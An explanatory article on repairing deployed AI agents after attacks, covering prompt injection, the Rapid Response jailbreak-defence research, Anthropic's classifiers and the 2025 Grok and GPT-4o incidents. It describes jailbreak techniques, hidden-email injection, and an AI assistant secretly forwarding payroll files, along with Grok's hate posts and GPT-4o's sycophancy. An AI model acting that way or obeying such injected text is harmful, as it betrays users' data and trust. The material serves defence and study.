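# Updating deployed AI agents after a security incident

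## What can be changed in a deployed agent after an attack

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can, for example, read mail, browse the web and run code as well as answer questions. An attacker who gains control of the agent can use the same tools. After a successful attack, the operator has a live system with a known weakness and usually cannot leave it switched off for long. The four main ways to change the system are to rewrite the agent's instructions, adjust the filters and rules around it, retrain the underlying model, or let the system learn as it runs.

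A hypothetical attack shows where each change would act. A firm gives its staff an office assistant that can read their mailboxes, search the shared drive and send email. An employee in accounts asks it to list the invoices due this week. One email contains an ordinary invoice. Below the invoice, in white text on a white background, the attacker has written that the auditors need the payroll folder and that the assistant should forward its contents to a given address and leave this out of the summary. The assistant forwards the files and then returns a correct list of invoices.

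Real attacks come close to this. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a hypothetical email that makes an agent forward tax documents when the user has asked only for a summary of unread mail. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda has since found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as their human readers. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 5 December 2026) reports three similar methods, together named ReLeak, of stealing data through Microsoft's assistant without a click from the victim.

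### The parts of an agent

The office assistant runs on a model whose weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to a given text. The firm rents access to the model from a provider and never handles the weights. Before each task, the firm's software places standing instructions, often called the system prompt, in the model's context, which is the text the model works from. Tools are functions the model can call, such as searching the drive or sending mail. Permissions set what each tool can reach. The assistant could search every shared folder and send mail to any address. Memory holds notes that the agent saves in one session and reads in later ones. A guardrail is a classifier or rule outside the main model that screens inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. The firm's only guardrail was its spam filter.

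*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) treats all of these parts as one system to defend, because a sentence that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Willison (2025) identifies three features that together make theft easy: access to private data, exposure to content an attacker can write, and a way to send data out. The office assistant has all three, and removing any one of them would have prevented this theft. Willison reports that vendors who learned of such flaws in their products usually responded by blocking the agent's way to send data out.

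### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

The attack on the office assistant is a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content an agent reads to make the agent serve the attacker instead of its user. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give help that its developers trained it to refuse. For example, an employee who wants a fake bank email for a fraud might tell the model it is research for a novel. That employee is both user and attacker, whereas the user is often the victim of an injection. The categories overlap, as Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note, because an injected instruction may also be meant to break the model's safety rules.

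The repair depends on whether a request is suspect because of its content or its source. A request for a fraudulent bank email is suspect whoever types it, so a filter can often detect it from the wording alone. "Forward the payroll folder" is a normal instruction from the payroll manager, so a filter can't identify it as an attack without checking where it came from.

Language models are bad at keeping track of where text came from. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the typed text to the database in a form that it never executes. Language models have no equivalent, because instructions, emails and invoices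 all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (the fragments of text that it processes), and it predicts the next token from the whole sequence. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete cure, and OpenAI also considers a full solution unlikely, but an update can still make the next attack rarer or less damaging.

### From detection to return to service

Suppose the firm discovers the theft when an administrator sees in the mail log that forty attachments were sent to an unknown domain. Many organisations would have noticed later. Incident responders at Microsoft warn that companies without monitoring suited to AI systems may first hear of a problem from customers or social media. David C recommends logging tool calls, including failed ones, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their early attempts leave traces.

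The firm's IT staff next contain the incident, before anyone fully understands the cause. They disable the send-mail tool, revoke the assistant's access to the shared drive and quarantine the email. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an industry guide from the Coalition for Secure AI, sets out similar steps, and includes resetting the agent's memory, if it has one, after taking forensic copies. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises replacing any keys that a suspect tool could have reached, and choosing containment measures that staff can later reverse. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies in four other countries recommend mechanisms that automatically cut an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

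Containment gives IT time to respond but doesn't fix the weakness. With the send-mail tool off, the assistant would still try to follow the hidden paragraph, and would fail only because it couldn't send mail. Once IT restores the tool, the same email works again. An update changes how the system handles future inputs while its tools are available.

The firm needs to diagnose the incident before it can choose an update. Its staff establish which users, emails and files the incident involved, which tools the agent called, and whether anything entered its memory. It is harder to determine why the model followed the attacker's instructions. The same input can produce different outputs on different runs, so investigators need the original outputs as well as the prompts. Microsoft's responders caution that even then, an investigation may narrow the contributing factors without isolating one defect.

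Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* sets out a timetable for the repair. Responders block known bad inputs and restrict access in the first hour, extend those measures to variants within 24 hours, and change classifiers or models over the following days or weeks. A watch period follows each stage. For the office assistant, that means blocking the sender at once, searching every mailbox for similar emails by the next day, and updating the system the week after. After the update passes its pre-release checks, IT restores the send-mail tool to a few employees first, then to the rest.

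### Four kinds of update

| Update | What changes | Who can change it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt patch | The standing instructions | The operator, or the provider for instructions of its own | Restore the earlier text |
| Guardrail update | A rule or classifier outside the main model | The operator for its own rules; the supplier for a bought-in classifier | Reload the earlier rule or classifier |
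| Retraining | The model's weights | Whoever controls the weights, usually the provider | Redeploy the earlier version |
| Online learning | Memory, stored rules or weights, during use | The operator designs the process; incoming data then drives it | Restore a saved state from before the bad data |

A prompt patch changes the agent's standing instructions but not the model's weights. The firm could add a line telling the agent to treat text inside an email as information, never as a command. This could be done in minutes, but the model may not follow the new line every time.

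*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public trial of such instructions. Irarrázaval invited strangers to email his assistant and try to extract a file of secrets. The assistant's security instructions were four short prohibitions, including one against revealing credentials because of anything in an email. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and nobody obtained the file. This result can't be attributed to the prohibitions alone. The model was Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had trained to resist prompt injection, and Irarrázaval had also told the assistant not to reply to emails. After about 500 messages, the assistant also recorded in its memory that it was probably facing a coordinated security exercise. Irarrázaval suspects that a less capable model would have given a different result.

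The firm can update the assistant's guardrails by installing a classifier that looks for hidden instructions in incoming mail, or by forbidding the assistant to send attachments outside the company. The classifier has to recognise the attack, while the rule works even on attacks nobody has seen before but also stops some legitimate mail. Specialists disagree about how far to trust classifiers. Microsoft's responders regard lists of blocked inputs as a stopgap and better classifiers as part of a lasting fix. Willison is deeply suspicious of products that advertise a 95% detection rate, which he considers a failing grade in web security. David C would put most of the effort into fixed limits on what the system can do. His argument is persuasive for the office assistant, because few employees need it to send payroll files outside the company.

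Retraining means changing a model's weights on new data and releasing the result as a new version. It can change the tendency that the attack exploited, in this case the model's readiness to obey text in an email. The firm has to wait for the provider to retrain a rented model, though a company running a model with downloadable weights could retrain it itself. The Coalition for Secure AI similarly assigns providers responsibility for the model's robustness and standard guardrails, and customers responsibility for prompts, application-level filters and incident detection. A classifier is also a model, so its supplier can retrain it without changing the agent's weights. Providers often combine methods, as OpenAI did when it released a retrained browser agent with stronger safeguards around it.

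With online learning, the system updates continuously from its own use, without a separate release for each change. The office assistant might store a short lesson after each attack that staff confirm, and consult those lessons when it opens new mail. This could protect it within minutes. Undoing a mistake is harder than with the other methods, because the harmful change may be one among hundreds of good ones. A rollback, which returns a live system to an earlier version, would discard the good changes too unless the operator has recorded which input produced which change. The Coalition for Secure AI asks for a related record wherever user inputs may become training data.

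### Measuring whether an update worked

Suppose the firm installs the email classifier and tests it on 1,000 harmless emails and 100 that carry hidden instructions. The figures are invented.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful emails | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless emails | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the guardrail wrongly blocks: 20 of 1,000, or 2%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs that it wrongly lets through: 10 of 100, or 10%. Researchers often combine two related quantities in one score. Precision is the share of blocked emails that really were harmful, 90 of 110, or about 0.82. Recall is the share of harmful emails that the guardrail blocked, 90 of 100, or 0.90. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

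F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.86

F1 falls when a classifier misses attacks or blocks harmless inputs. It also depends on the share of test emails that are attacks. With 100,000 harmless emails and the same error rates, the classifier would wrongly block 2,000 of them and F1 would drop to about 0.08. A high F1 on a test set with many attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well the classifier would work on a mailbox where attacks are rare.

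The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve their aim, and it describes the whole agent. If the classifier blocks 90 of 100 emails containing hidden instructions, and the model forwards files in response to four of the ten that pass, the rate is 4%. The rate depends on what the testers count as success. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that a jailbreak that yields unsafe text is not equivalent to an agent sending an unauthorised email, so figures from different tests may not be comparable.

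Replaying the original attack is an obvious but weak test of an update, partly because the attack can fail by chance. If the invoice email succeeded in only 5% of runs before the update, a single replay would fail 95% of the time even if the update had done nothing. The testers would need 59 failed replays in a row before the probability of seeing that result with an ineffective update fell below 5%.

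The other weakness is that attackers can reword their requests. A filter that blocks the exact sentence from the invoice will stop every replay, but it may miss the same request in Italian or in a calendar invitation. One participant in Irarrázaval's trial sent 20 variations in four minutes. A useful test therefore includes unseen variants, which are attacks with the same aim and method that the people or programs preparing the update did not have. Comparing the success rates on the original attack and on these variants shows how far the protection extends beyond the examples used to develop it.

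An update can go wrong in three main ways. It can cause a regression, where something that worked before stops working, as when the assistant no longer forwards genuine invoices to the firm's accountants. It can overfit to the attack, so that it stops the examples seen but not close variants. Updates that learn from examples, such as retraining, online learning or a newly trained classifier, are also vulnerable to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants training examples that make the system fail in a way the attacker chose, such as treating all mail from a competitor as hostile.

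## Five quick fixes compared on the same jailbreaks: RapidResponseBench

In November 2024, Peng, Michael and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, proposed that developers should expect some jailbreaks to succeed and get better at repairing their systems afterwards. *Rapid Response* compares five quick repairs on RapidResponseBench, a benchmark built for the purpose. The researchers tested chat models without tools, so the results apply directly to jailbreaks and only by analogy to hijacked agents. An agent's operator could still make the same repairs, and because the researchers tried all five against the same attacks, readers can see which ones overfit.

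### The case for fast repair

Defences meant to stop every attack had a poor record. Attackers had publicly broken even representation rerouting within hours of its release. This training method disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful text. Researchers had also written thousands of papers over a decade on protecting image classifiers from doctored images, but Nicholas Carlini, a specialist in such attacks, called the result "limited progress".

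Peng and colleagues argued that even if no fixed defence lasts, a developer can limit misuse by watching for new jailbreaks and blocking the whole class after seeing a few examples. The developer has to notice the jailbreak, generalise from those few examples, and release the fix before attackers have done much harm. RapidResponseBench tests only the generalising. The researchers assumed that a developer could recognise a harmful answer after sending it, but not while the model was still writing it. A careful check may be too slow or too expensive to run on every answer as it appears.

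### Turning one jailbreak into a thousand

A developer who has seen a jailbreak once has very little training data. The researchers addressed this with proliferation, which uses a language model to generate many similar training examples from a few observed attacks.

The researchers showed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a Meta model with downloadable weights, an observed jailbreak, such as a harmful request hidden in a film script, along with a different harmful request. They asked the model to summarise how the jailbreak worked and then to write a new prompt that used the same trick for the new request. Meta had trained the model to refuse such tasks, so the researchers also wrote the opening words of its reply, which makes a model more likely to continue. They repeated this 1,000 times for each attack strategy, spreading the attempts evenly over different harmful requests. Training a classifier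 on prompts that use the same trick for many subjects should teach it to recognise the trick.

The model received only one observed jailbreak at a time. A real defender wouldn't know which attacks in a log belonged together, so the team didn't let the system group them either.

Proliferation resembles automated red-teaming, in which one model searches for ways to break another, but it produces variants of an attack that has already worked rather than looking for new kinds of attack.

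Many of the generated prompts missed their target. In one case, the model was supposed to imitate a jailbreak with a request about bombs, but it wrote a request for a household device that could warn a community of an emergency. The final training sets held about 1,000 attacks per strategy, which suggests that the team kept most of these failures. Training a classifier on fairly innocent requests labeled "jailbreak" could make it block more harmless prompts.

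### The five fixes

All five fixes used the observed jailbreaks, the generated ones and a set of harmless prompts. Four changed a guardrail that screened the user's input, and one changed the text that reached the chat model. None changed the chat model's weights.

The simplest guardrail was a set of regular expressions, which are patterns that match certain strings of characters. For every attack, the team asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write one. A program checked whether the pattern caught the attack without matching known harmless prompts. If the pattern failed, Claude received the error and tried again, up to five times. The guardrail blocked any input that matched at least one of the surviving patterns.

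For the fine-tuned guard, the team retrained Llama Guard 2, Meta's 8-billion-parameter language model for labeling prompts as safe or unsafe. They trained it for one pass on 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts. They used low-rank adaptation, a low-compute form of training that adjusts a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. They then reset the blocking threshold so that the system refused harmless prompts in the training data as often as it had before.

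Another fix converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The team then fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to separate attacks from harmless prompts. They gave each harmless prompt five times the weight of an attack, presumably to reduce false positives.

The team also tried improving Llama Guard 2 without training. When a new prompt arrived, the software found the five most similar attacks in its store and placed them in the guard's context as examples. An operator could add a new attack to such a store within seconds.

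The last fix added a defensive text to the end of the user's prompt. Claude wrote the text, and the team tested whether it stopped a known jailbreak while still letting the chat model answer a similar harmless question. Claude had up to five turns to pass this test. Its instructions were to remind the chat model of its principles and encourage it to weigh the request, but never to order a refusal outright. For each new prompt, the software chose a stored text by comparing the prompt with earlier attacks. This is close to a prompt patch, except that the added words vary from one message to the next.

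### The attacks and the targets

The researchers used six published jailbreak strategies. For each, they prepared one form that the defender could learn from and a variant that the defender never saw.

| Strategy | Form the defender saw | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second model rewrites the request until the target complies | Adds translated words, misspellings and random characters |
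| ReNeLLM | The request sits inside a table or program for the model to complete | The request sits inside a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | The user asks for a warning label in place of a refusal | The user also dictates how the reply begins |
| Many-shot | The prompt contains many examples of a model complying | The prompt contains more examples |
| Crescendo | The conversation moves towards the forbidden topic by degrees | The user's messages are in code |
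| Cipher | The request is in a Caesar cipher or ASCII numbers | The request is in Morse code |

The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a public collection. The team randomly drew three sets of 100 with no overlap, one for the defender's examples, one for the test on the same strategies and one for the test on variants. Even the easier test, on the same strategies, therefore used requests that were not in the defender's examples.

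The jailbreaks targeted OpenAI's GPT-4o and two smaller chat models with downloadable weights, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard 2 screened the inputs to each model. A separate classifier based on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled each attack as successful or not, so any labelling errors affect the success rates. To measure the effect on ordinary users, the researchers counted how often each repaired system refused queries from WildChat, a collection of real messages to ChatGPT.

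### Results after a single example

With one observed example of each strategy, the fine-tuned guard cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on the same strategies and 93.6% on the variants across the three targets. These reductions are relative to the success rate before the repair. If a strategy and its variant had each succeeded 50 times in 100, the strategy would succeed about 0.2 times in 100 afterward and the variant about 3.2 times, or about 16 times as often.

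The matching rules also did well on the same strategies, reducing attack success more than fifteenfold, but they did much worse on variants. They overfitted to the attack, probably because a pattern matches only the surface of a text. A rule that recognises a request in ASCII numbers won't match the same request in Morse code. The embedding classifier also lost much of its effect on variants. The guard with similar examples in its context lost less, and the defensive text sometimes did better on variants than on the original strategies. Attack success rates generally fell further when the researchers supplied more observed examples.

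Much of the fine-tuned guard's advantage came from proliferation. The team varied the number of generation attempts from zero to 1,000 per strategy, always starting from one observed jailbreak. They kept the training set the same size by repeating examples where necessary, so its size can't explain the difference. Attackers' average success rate against the fine-tuned guard, across original strategies and variants, fell from 12% without proliferation to about 1.3% with the maximum. Against the matching rules and the embedding classifier, it roughly halved.

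Without proliferation, the defensive text beat both the fine-tuned guard and the matching rules. But it barely improved as generated examples accumulated, and the fine-tuned guard overtook it. An operator with a single example and no way to generate more might reasonably start with the defensive text and switch to a fine-tuned guard when more examples become available.

Increasing the number of attempts helped more than using a more capable generator. The researchers tried generators from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. The jailbreaks' success rate against the fine-tuned guard was about 40% lower with the strongest generator than with the weakest, though the decline was not steady, and the other fixes hardly benefited. Developers can probably get most of the gain by running a mid-sized model many times.

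### Weak points in the comparison

The fine-tuned guard also increased refusals of harmless queries the least, but the test was easy for it. The harmless prompts in its training set came from WildChat, as did the queries in the refusal test. Peng and colleagues note that Llama Guard 2 had probably not been trained on WildChat before, so part of the good result may reflect a better fit to that collection. The test queries had also been filtered for inappropriate content, which probably removed many of the borderline requests that a guard is most likely to misclassify, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses. A fairer test would have used harmless prompts from another source, including many on sensitive subjects.

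The researchers chose the attack variants in advance, so the attacks did not adapt to the fixes. Some variants are also mild, such as the many-shot one, which simply uses more examples. A real attacker could keep sending prompts to the repaired system until one passed, and an incident during the experiment suggests that this may take little effort. The standard many-shot attack failed completely against Llama Guard 2 until the team added a note to each message asserting that the message was safe. The guard is a language model and tends to follow instructions, so it let the attack through. The paper does not establish how well the fixes would hold up against people who know how they work. Anyone whose prompts are included in the observed jailbreaks also has some influence over the training data, which makes poisoning possible.

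The five fixes also leave a gap for agents, because they all examine or extend the user's message, while a prompt injection arrives in an email, a web page or a file. An operator could apply the same guard to that material, but the guard could not learn from a thousand generated rewordings of "forward the payroll folder" who is entitled to make that request.

### Low-stakes failures

Rapid response does not prevent the first successful attacks, so it makes sense only if those attacks do limited harm. Peng and colleagues discuss this condition in terms of low-stakes failures, and they would not rely on rapid response alone where a single harmful answer could cause great damage.

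Blocking jailbreaks quickly hinders an attacker with a long project more than one with a single question. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new public jailbreak appears every 30 days and the developer takes three days to block it. A working jailbreak is then available one day in ten. Someone who needs a model's help repeatedly over several months will keep losing access, while someone who needs one answer only has to wait for the right day. If the developer takes six days instead, the share of days with a working jailbreak doubles, which matters a great deal to the first person but rather little to the second.

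Attackers' habits also affect the outcome. If people usually try a new jailbreak on something trivial first, such as making the model swear, the developer may detect it before anyone uses it for something dangerous. Early detection is also more likely if most people who find jailbreaks are well-meaning and use similar techniques to criminals. Peng and colleagues regard both conditions as open questions, and a developer has little control over either.

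Agents often don't meet the low-stakes condition. The office assistant that forwarded payroll files did all the damage in one run, and no later update could get the files back. Rapid response could still help the provider's other customers if the attacker sent the same email to hundreds of firms and one of them reported it early.

### Rapid response at Anthropic

Anthropic adopted the method for a risk that fits the condition better. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists proliferation among the company's repair methods and cites the research on it as an important reason to think fast repair is feasible. Anthropic expects that an amateur would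 need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build such a weapon, so a jailbreak that works for a few days should be of limited use. The company admits it can't be sure, because someone might extract a complete plan in one session and carry it out without further help.

These guardrails are also much stronger than Llama Guard 2. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues, describes a pair of classifiers that screen the user's prompts and the model's answers. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples generated from a written list of what it permits and forbids, and can update them by changing the list or adding examples. Anthropic reports that the first generation cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Rapid response therefore deals with the attacks that get past a strong fixed defence, whereas Peng and colleagues presented it as an alternative to one.

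Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a more realistic test of proliferation than the benchmark. The company took about 16,000 prompts that human testers had written to break its classifiers and split them by date. It generated variations on the earlier half, trained a classifier on them, and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. People wrote the later attacks in their own way, so they are better evidence of generalisation than variants that researchers designed. But those people had been attacking the old classifier, so it is unknown how many would have found a way around the new one.

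The same test revealed a regression that could easily have been missed on WildChat. The new classifier wrongly blocked 21.5% of the biology questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, up from 17.9% with the old one. Anthropic attributes this to heavier blocking of general biology and thinks adding more harmless examples of advanced biology to the training data would probably correct it.

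Training the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, but putting it into service could take days longer. Anthropic's plan allowed one to ten days for most adjustments to a classifier, and weeks or months if an attack required a new kind of defence. The Chinese security company Sangfor has also built a guardrail designed for fast retraining, with a target of less than a day.

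In 2025 Anthropic predicted that powerful, publicly known universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, would be available on 10–20% of days or fewer. Such jailbreaks were hard to find in an earlier public challenge about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four managed all eight, after an average of 50 hours' work.

By February 2026, Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak since the launch. But it wrote in its risk report that month that the jailbreaks paid testers found privately "took longer to remediate than we had hoped", though it had fixed all but the latest. It gave no repair times there, so outsiders can't check whether it met its target of one to ten days. The lack of public jailbreaks is better evidence that they are hard to find than that Anthropic fixes them quickly.

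Anthropic also changed how it looks for jailbreaks. It had planned to use slower, more accurate classifiers to search past conversations, but gave this lower priority because the results weren't actionable enough. It now pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, compared with $26,000 in 2025, and more than 100 hackers take part in a typical month. This makes the company more dependent on people who choose to report what they find. Its partial answer is that many jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, so fixing a reported one may also stop unreported ones.

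Anthropic's researchers have meanwhile rebuilt the classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a system in which a classifier that needs little computing power screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more, which reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it. The system used a fortieth of the computing power of the researchers' own baseline and refused 0.05% of production traffic. In 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. The refusal rate is an average over all users, few of whom ask graduate-level biology questions, so biologists could still be blocked often. Anthropic says it generally runs a dedicated bug bounty before making a significant change to its classifiers, which is a sensible check on a new system but delays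 its release.

A more public repair followed in the summer of 2026, after a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 prompted US export controls. The model returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks variants of the attack. Anthropic also gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than earlier models, so its classifiers block some probably harmless requests in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. As a result, the model may refuse legitimate requests from security staff.

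After Fable 5 returned to service, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, with five levels from informational to critical. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Staff can raise the level if no repair is likely soon. The scale is a draft and covers only cyberattacks, but it would help a developer judge whether a failure is low-stakes enough to wait for a normal update.

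A quick update also has no effect on traffic that never passes through the classifier. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers didn't run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors chat with the models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

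## Emergency changes to live chatbots: Grok and GPT-4o in 2025

Anthropic can train a new classifier in under an hour, but it may take days to reach users. A company can rewrite a chatbot's system prompt much faster. xAI and OpenAI both did so under public pressure in 2025 and later explained what had gone wrong.

Of the three incidents, only the unauthorised edit to xAI's Grok in May was a security breach. Grok's extremist posts in July and ChatGPT's flattery in April followed updates that the companies made themselves. Those two are still useful to security teams because the companies documented the emergency repairs unusually well.

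### The unauthorised edit to Grok

Grok replies publicly to users of the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the reply bot's system prompt without authorisation. xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic (the full statement is in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*). Users who asked about unrelated matters, such as why companies find it hard to replace their software, got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. The problem lasted a few hours, according to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, but xAI gave no end time.

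The person who edited Grok's system prompt didn't need a jailbreak or access to the model's weights, because Grok was working as designed when it followed the prompt. xAI already required a review of prompt changes, but this person circumvented it. The company didn't name the person, publish the inserted text or explain how the person got past the review.

xAI announced three changes. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every edit. It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. And it would set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed.

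The review process had probably been weak for some time. In February, users had found an instruction that stopped Grok from naming Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts that xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. In a post that Willison preserved, Igor Babuschkin of xAI wrote that the employee thought the change would help and hadn't asked anyone to confirm it.

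### Sixteen hours in July

In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" in an answer about political violence and promised to fix it. xAI loosened the bot's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). On 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported complaints about the new wording. xAI changed the instructions several more times that month.

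| July 2025, Pacific time | Change |
|---|---|
| 4–6 July | xAI adds instructions to treat media viewpoints as biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims |
| 7 July, about 11 p.m. | A code update brings old, deprecated instructions back into use |
| 8 July, about 3 p.m. | xAI disables the bot's replies, 16 hours after the update |
| 11 July | xAI adds instructions to be more independent and less trusting of mainstream media, and publishes its explanation that night |
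| 15 July | xAI restores an earlier prompt that allows "politically incorrect" claims, and separately patches its new model, Grok 4 |

During the 16 hours, Grok's posts praised Hitler and used the name "MechaHitler", sometimes without prompting. xAI's staff noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July, according to the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The faulty version had therefore run overnight, even though xAI had promised a monitoring team in May, and it stayed live for some hours after staff began investigating.

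To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. It blamed three lines in Grok's instructions. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two were instructions to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

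Most reviewers would probably have approved the second and third lines. But when a bot answers strangers in public, an instruction to reflect the tone of a post gives those strangers some control over the reply. Musk described Grok as "too compliant to user prompts". The result resembled a prompt injection, except that xAI's own instructions had made the bot easier to steer.

xAI removed the deprecated code, rebuilt the surrounding system and said it would publish the new prompt. Its statement described these repairs but no new step for reviewing changes. Publication had already failed once, because the line about political correctness was missing from the public history of Grok's prompts, as Willison discovered. Before xAI explained the failure, he had guessed that the cause was the public wording about biased media and politically incorrect claims. He recommended that xAI publish prompts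 automatically whenever it deploys them.

xAI also said the cause was independent of the underlying language model, according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The software developer Ian Bicking was sceptical, arguing that a small prompt change would not push other companies' models into Nazism. The two positions are compatible. The prompt could have triggered the behaviour while the model's training did too little to resist it, in which case deleting the lines would leave part of the weakness in place.

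Publicity about the failure then caused another one. Grok 4, released on 9 July, had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. On 15 July xAI added an instruction that third-party sources on the web and X "cannot be trusted" about Grok's identity, behaviour or preferences, and that the model should avoid searching on those topics. It later appended "even when asked", presumably to close a gap in the first wording. xAI said it would keep monitoring the problem but gave no success rate for the fix.

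No attacker was involved, but the July patch is one of the closest public examples of a prompt patch against misleading content that an agent reads. An attacker could plant such content deliberately. In February 2025, Fabian Stelzer showed that an X post containing an invented keyword and hidden instructions could control Grok 3's answer to any later question that used the keyword. The July patch would not stop that attack because it covers only questions about Grok itself.

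### How GPT-4o became a flatterer

OpenAI's failure began in training. To update GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, the company had it write responses to prompts, scored them with several reward signals, and adjusted the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measured qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked an answer.

For the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the facts. People often give agreeable answers a thumbs-up, so the new signal probably made the problem worse. This effect doesn't require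 anyone to manipulate the ratings, though an attacker could try to do so.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before release. Offline tests, which score a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, generally looked good. The A/B test generally looked good too. It gave a small group of users the new model and compared their behaviour with that of other users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, but this model was harmful to ordinary users.

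Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the people in the A/B test liked it. The company later called this "the wrong call" and said that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Employees who spoke to The New York Times remembered a clearer warning. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that the model, known internally as HH, validated users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had opened a chat channel to discuss the problem. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a specific warning and gave it too little weight.

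### Four days in April

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained almost immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and decided by Sunday that the update had failed.

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt late on Sunday night. Willison (2025) compared the old and new versions, which a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had extracted from ChatGPT. The old version included the line "Try to match the user's vibe". OpenAI replaced that passage with one that asked for warmth and honesty and included the instruction "Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery."

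An OpenAI employee said that the original system message had caused the flattery and that the company had found an "antidote". OpenAI later confirmed that the line about the user's vibe was not the cause, and other observers reported that the line had been in the message much longer. The patch could reduce the flattery without a correct diagnosis, but the retrained weights still had the same tendency.

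On Monday OpenAI began returning ChatGPT to the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the old model back by Tuesday and paying users were due to follow later that day. The prompt patch therefore provided some protection about a day before the rollback finished.

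OpenAI rolled GPT-4o back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was also too flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly acknowledged that the last couple of updates had this problem. The company accepted the known fault because returning to a still older version would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

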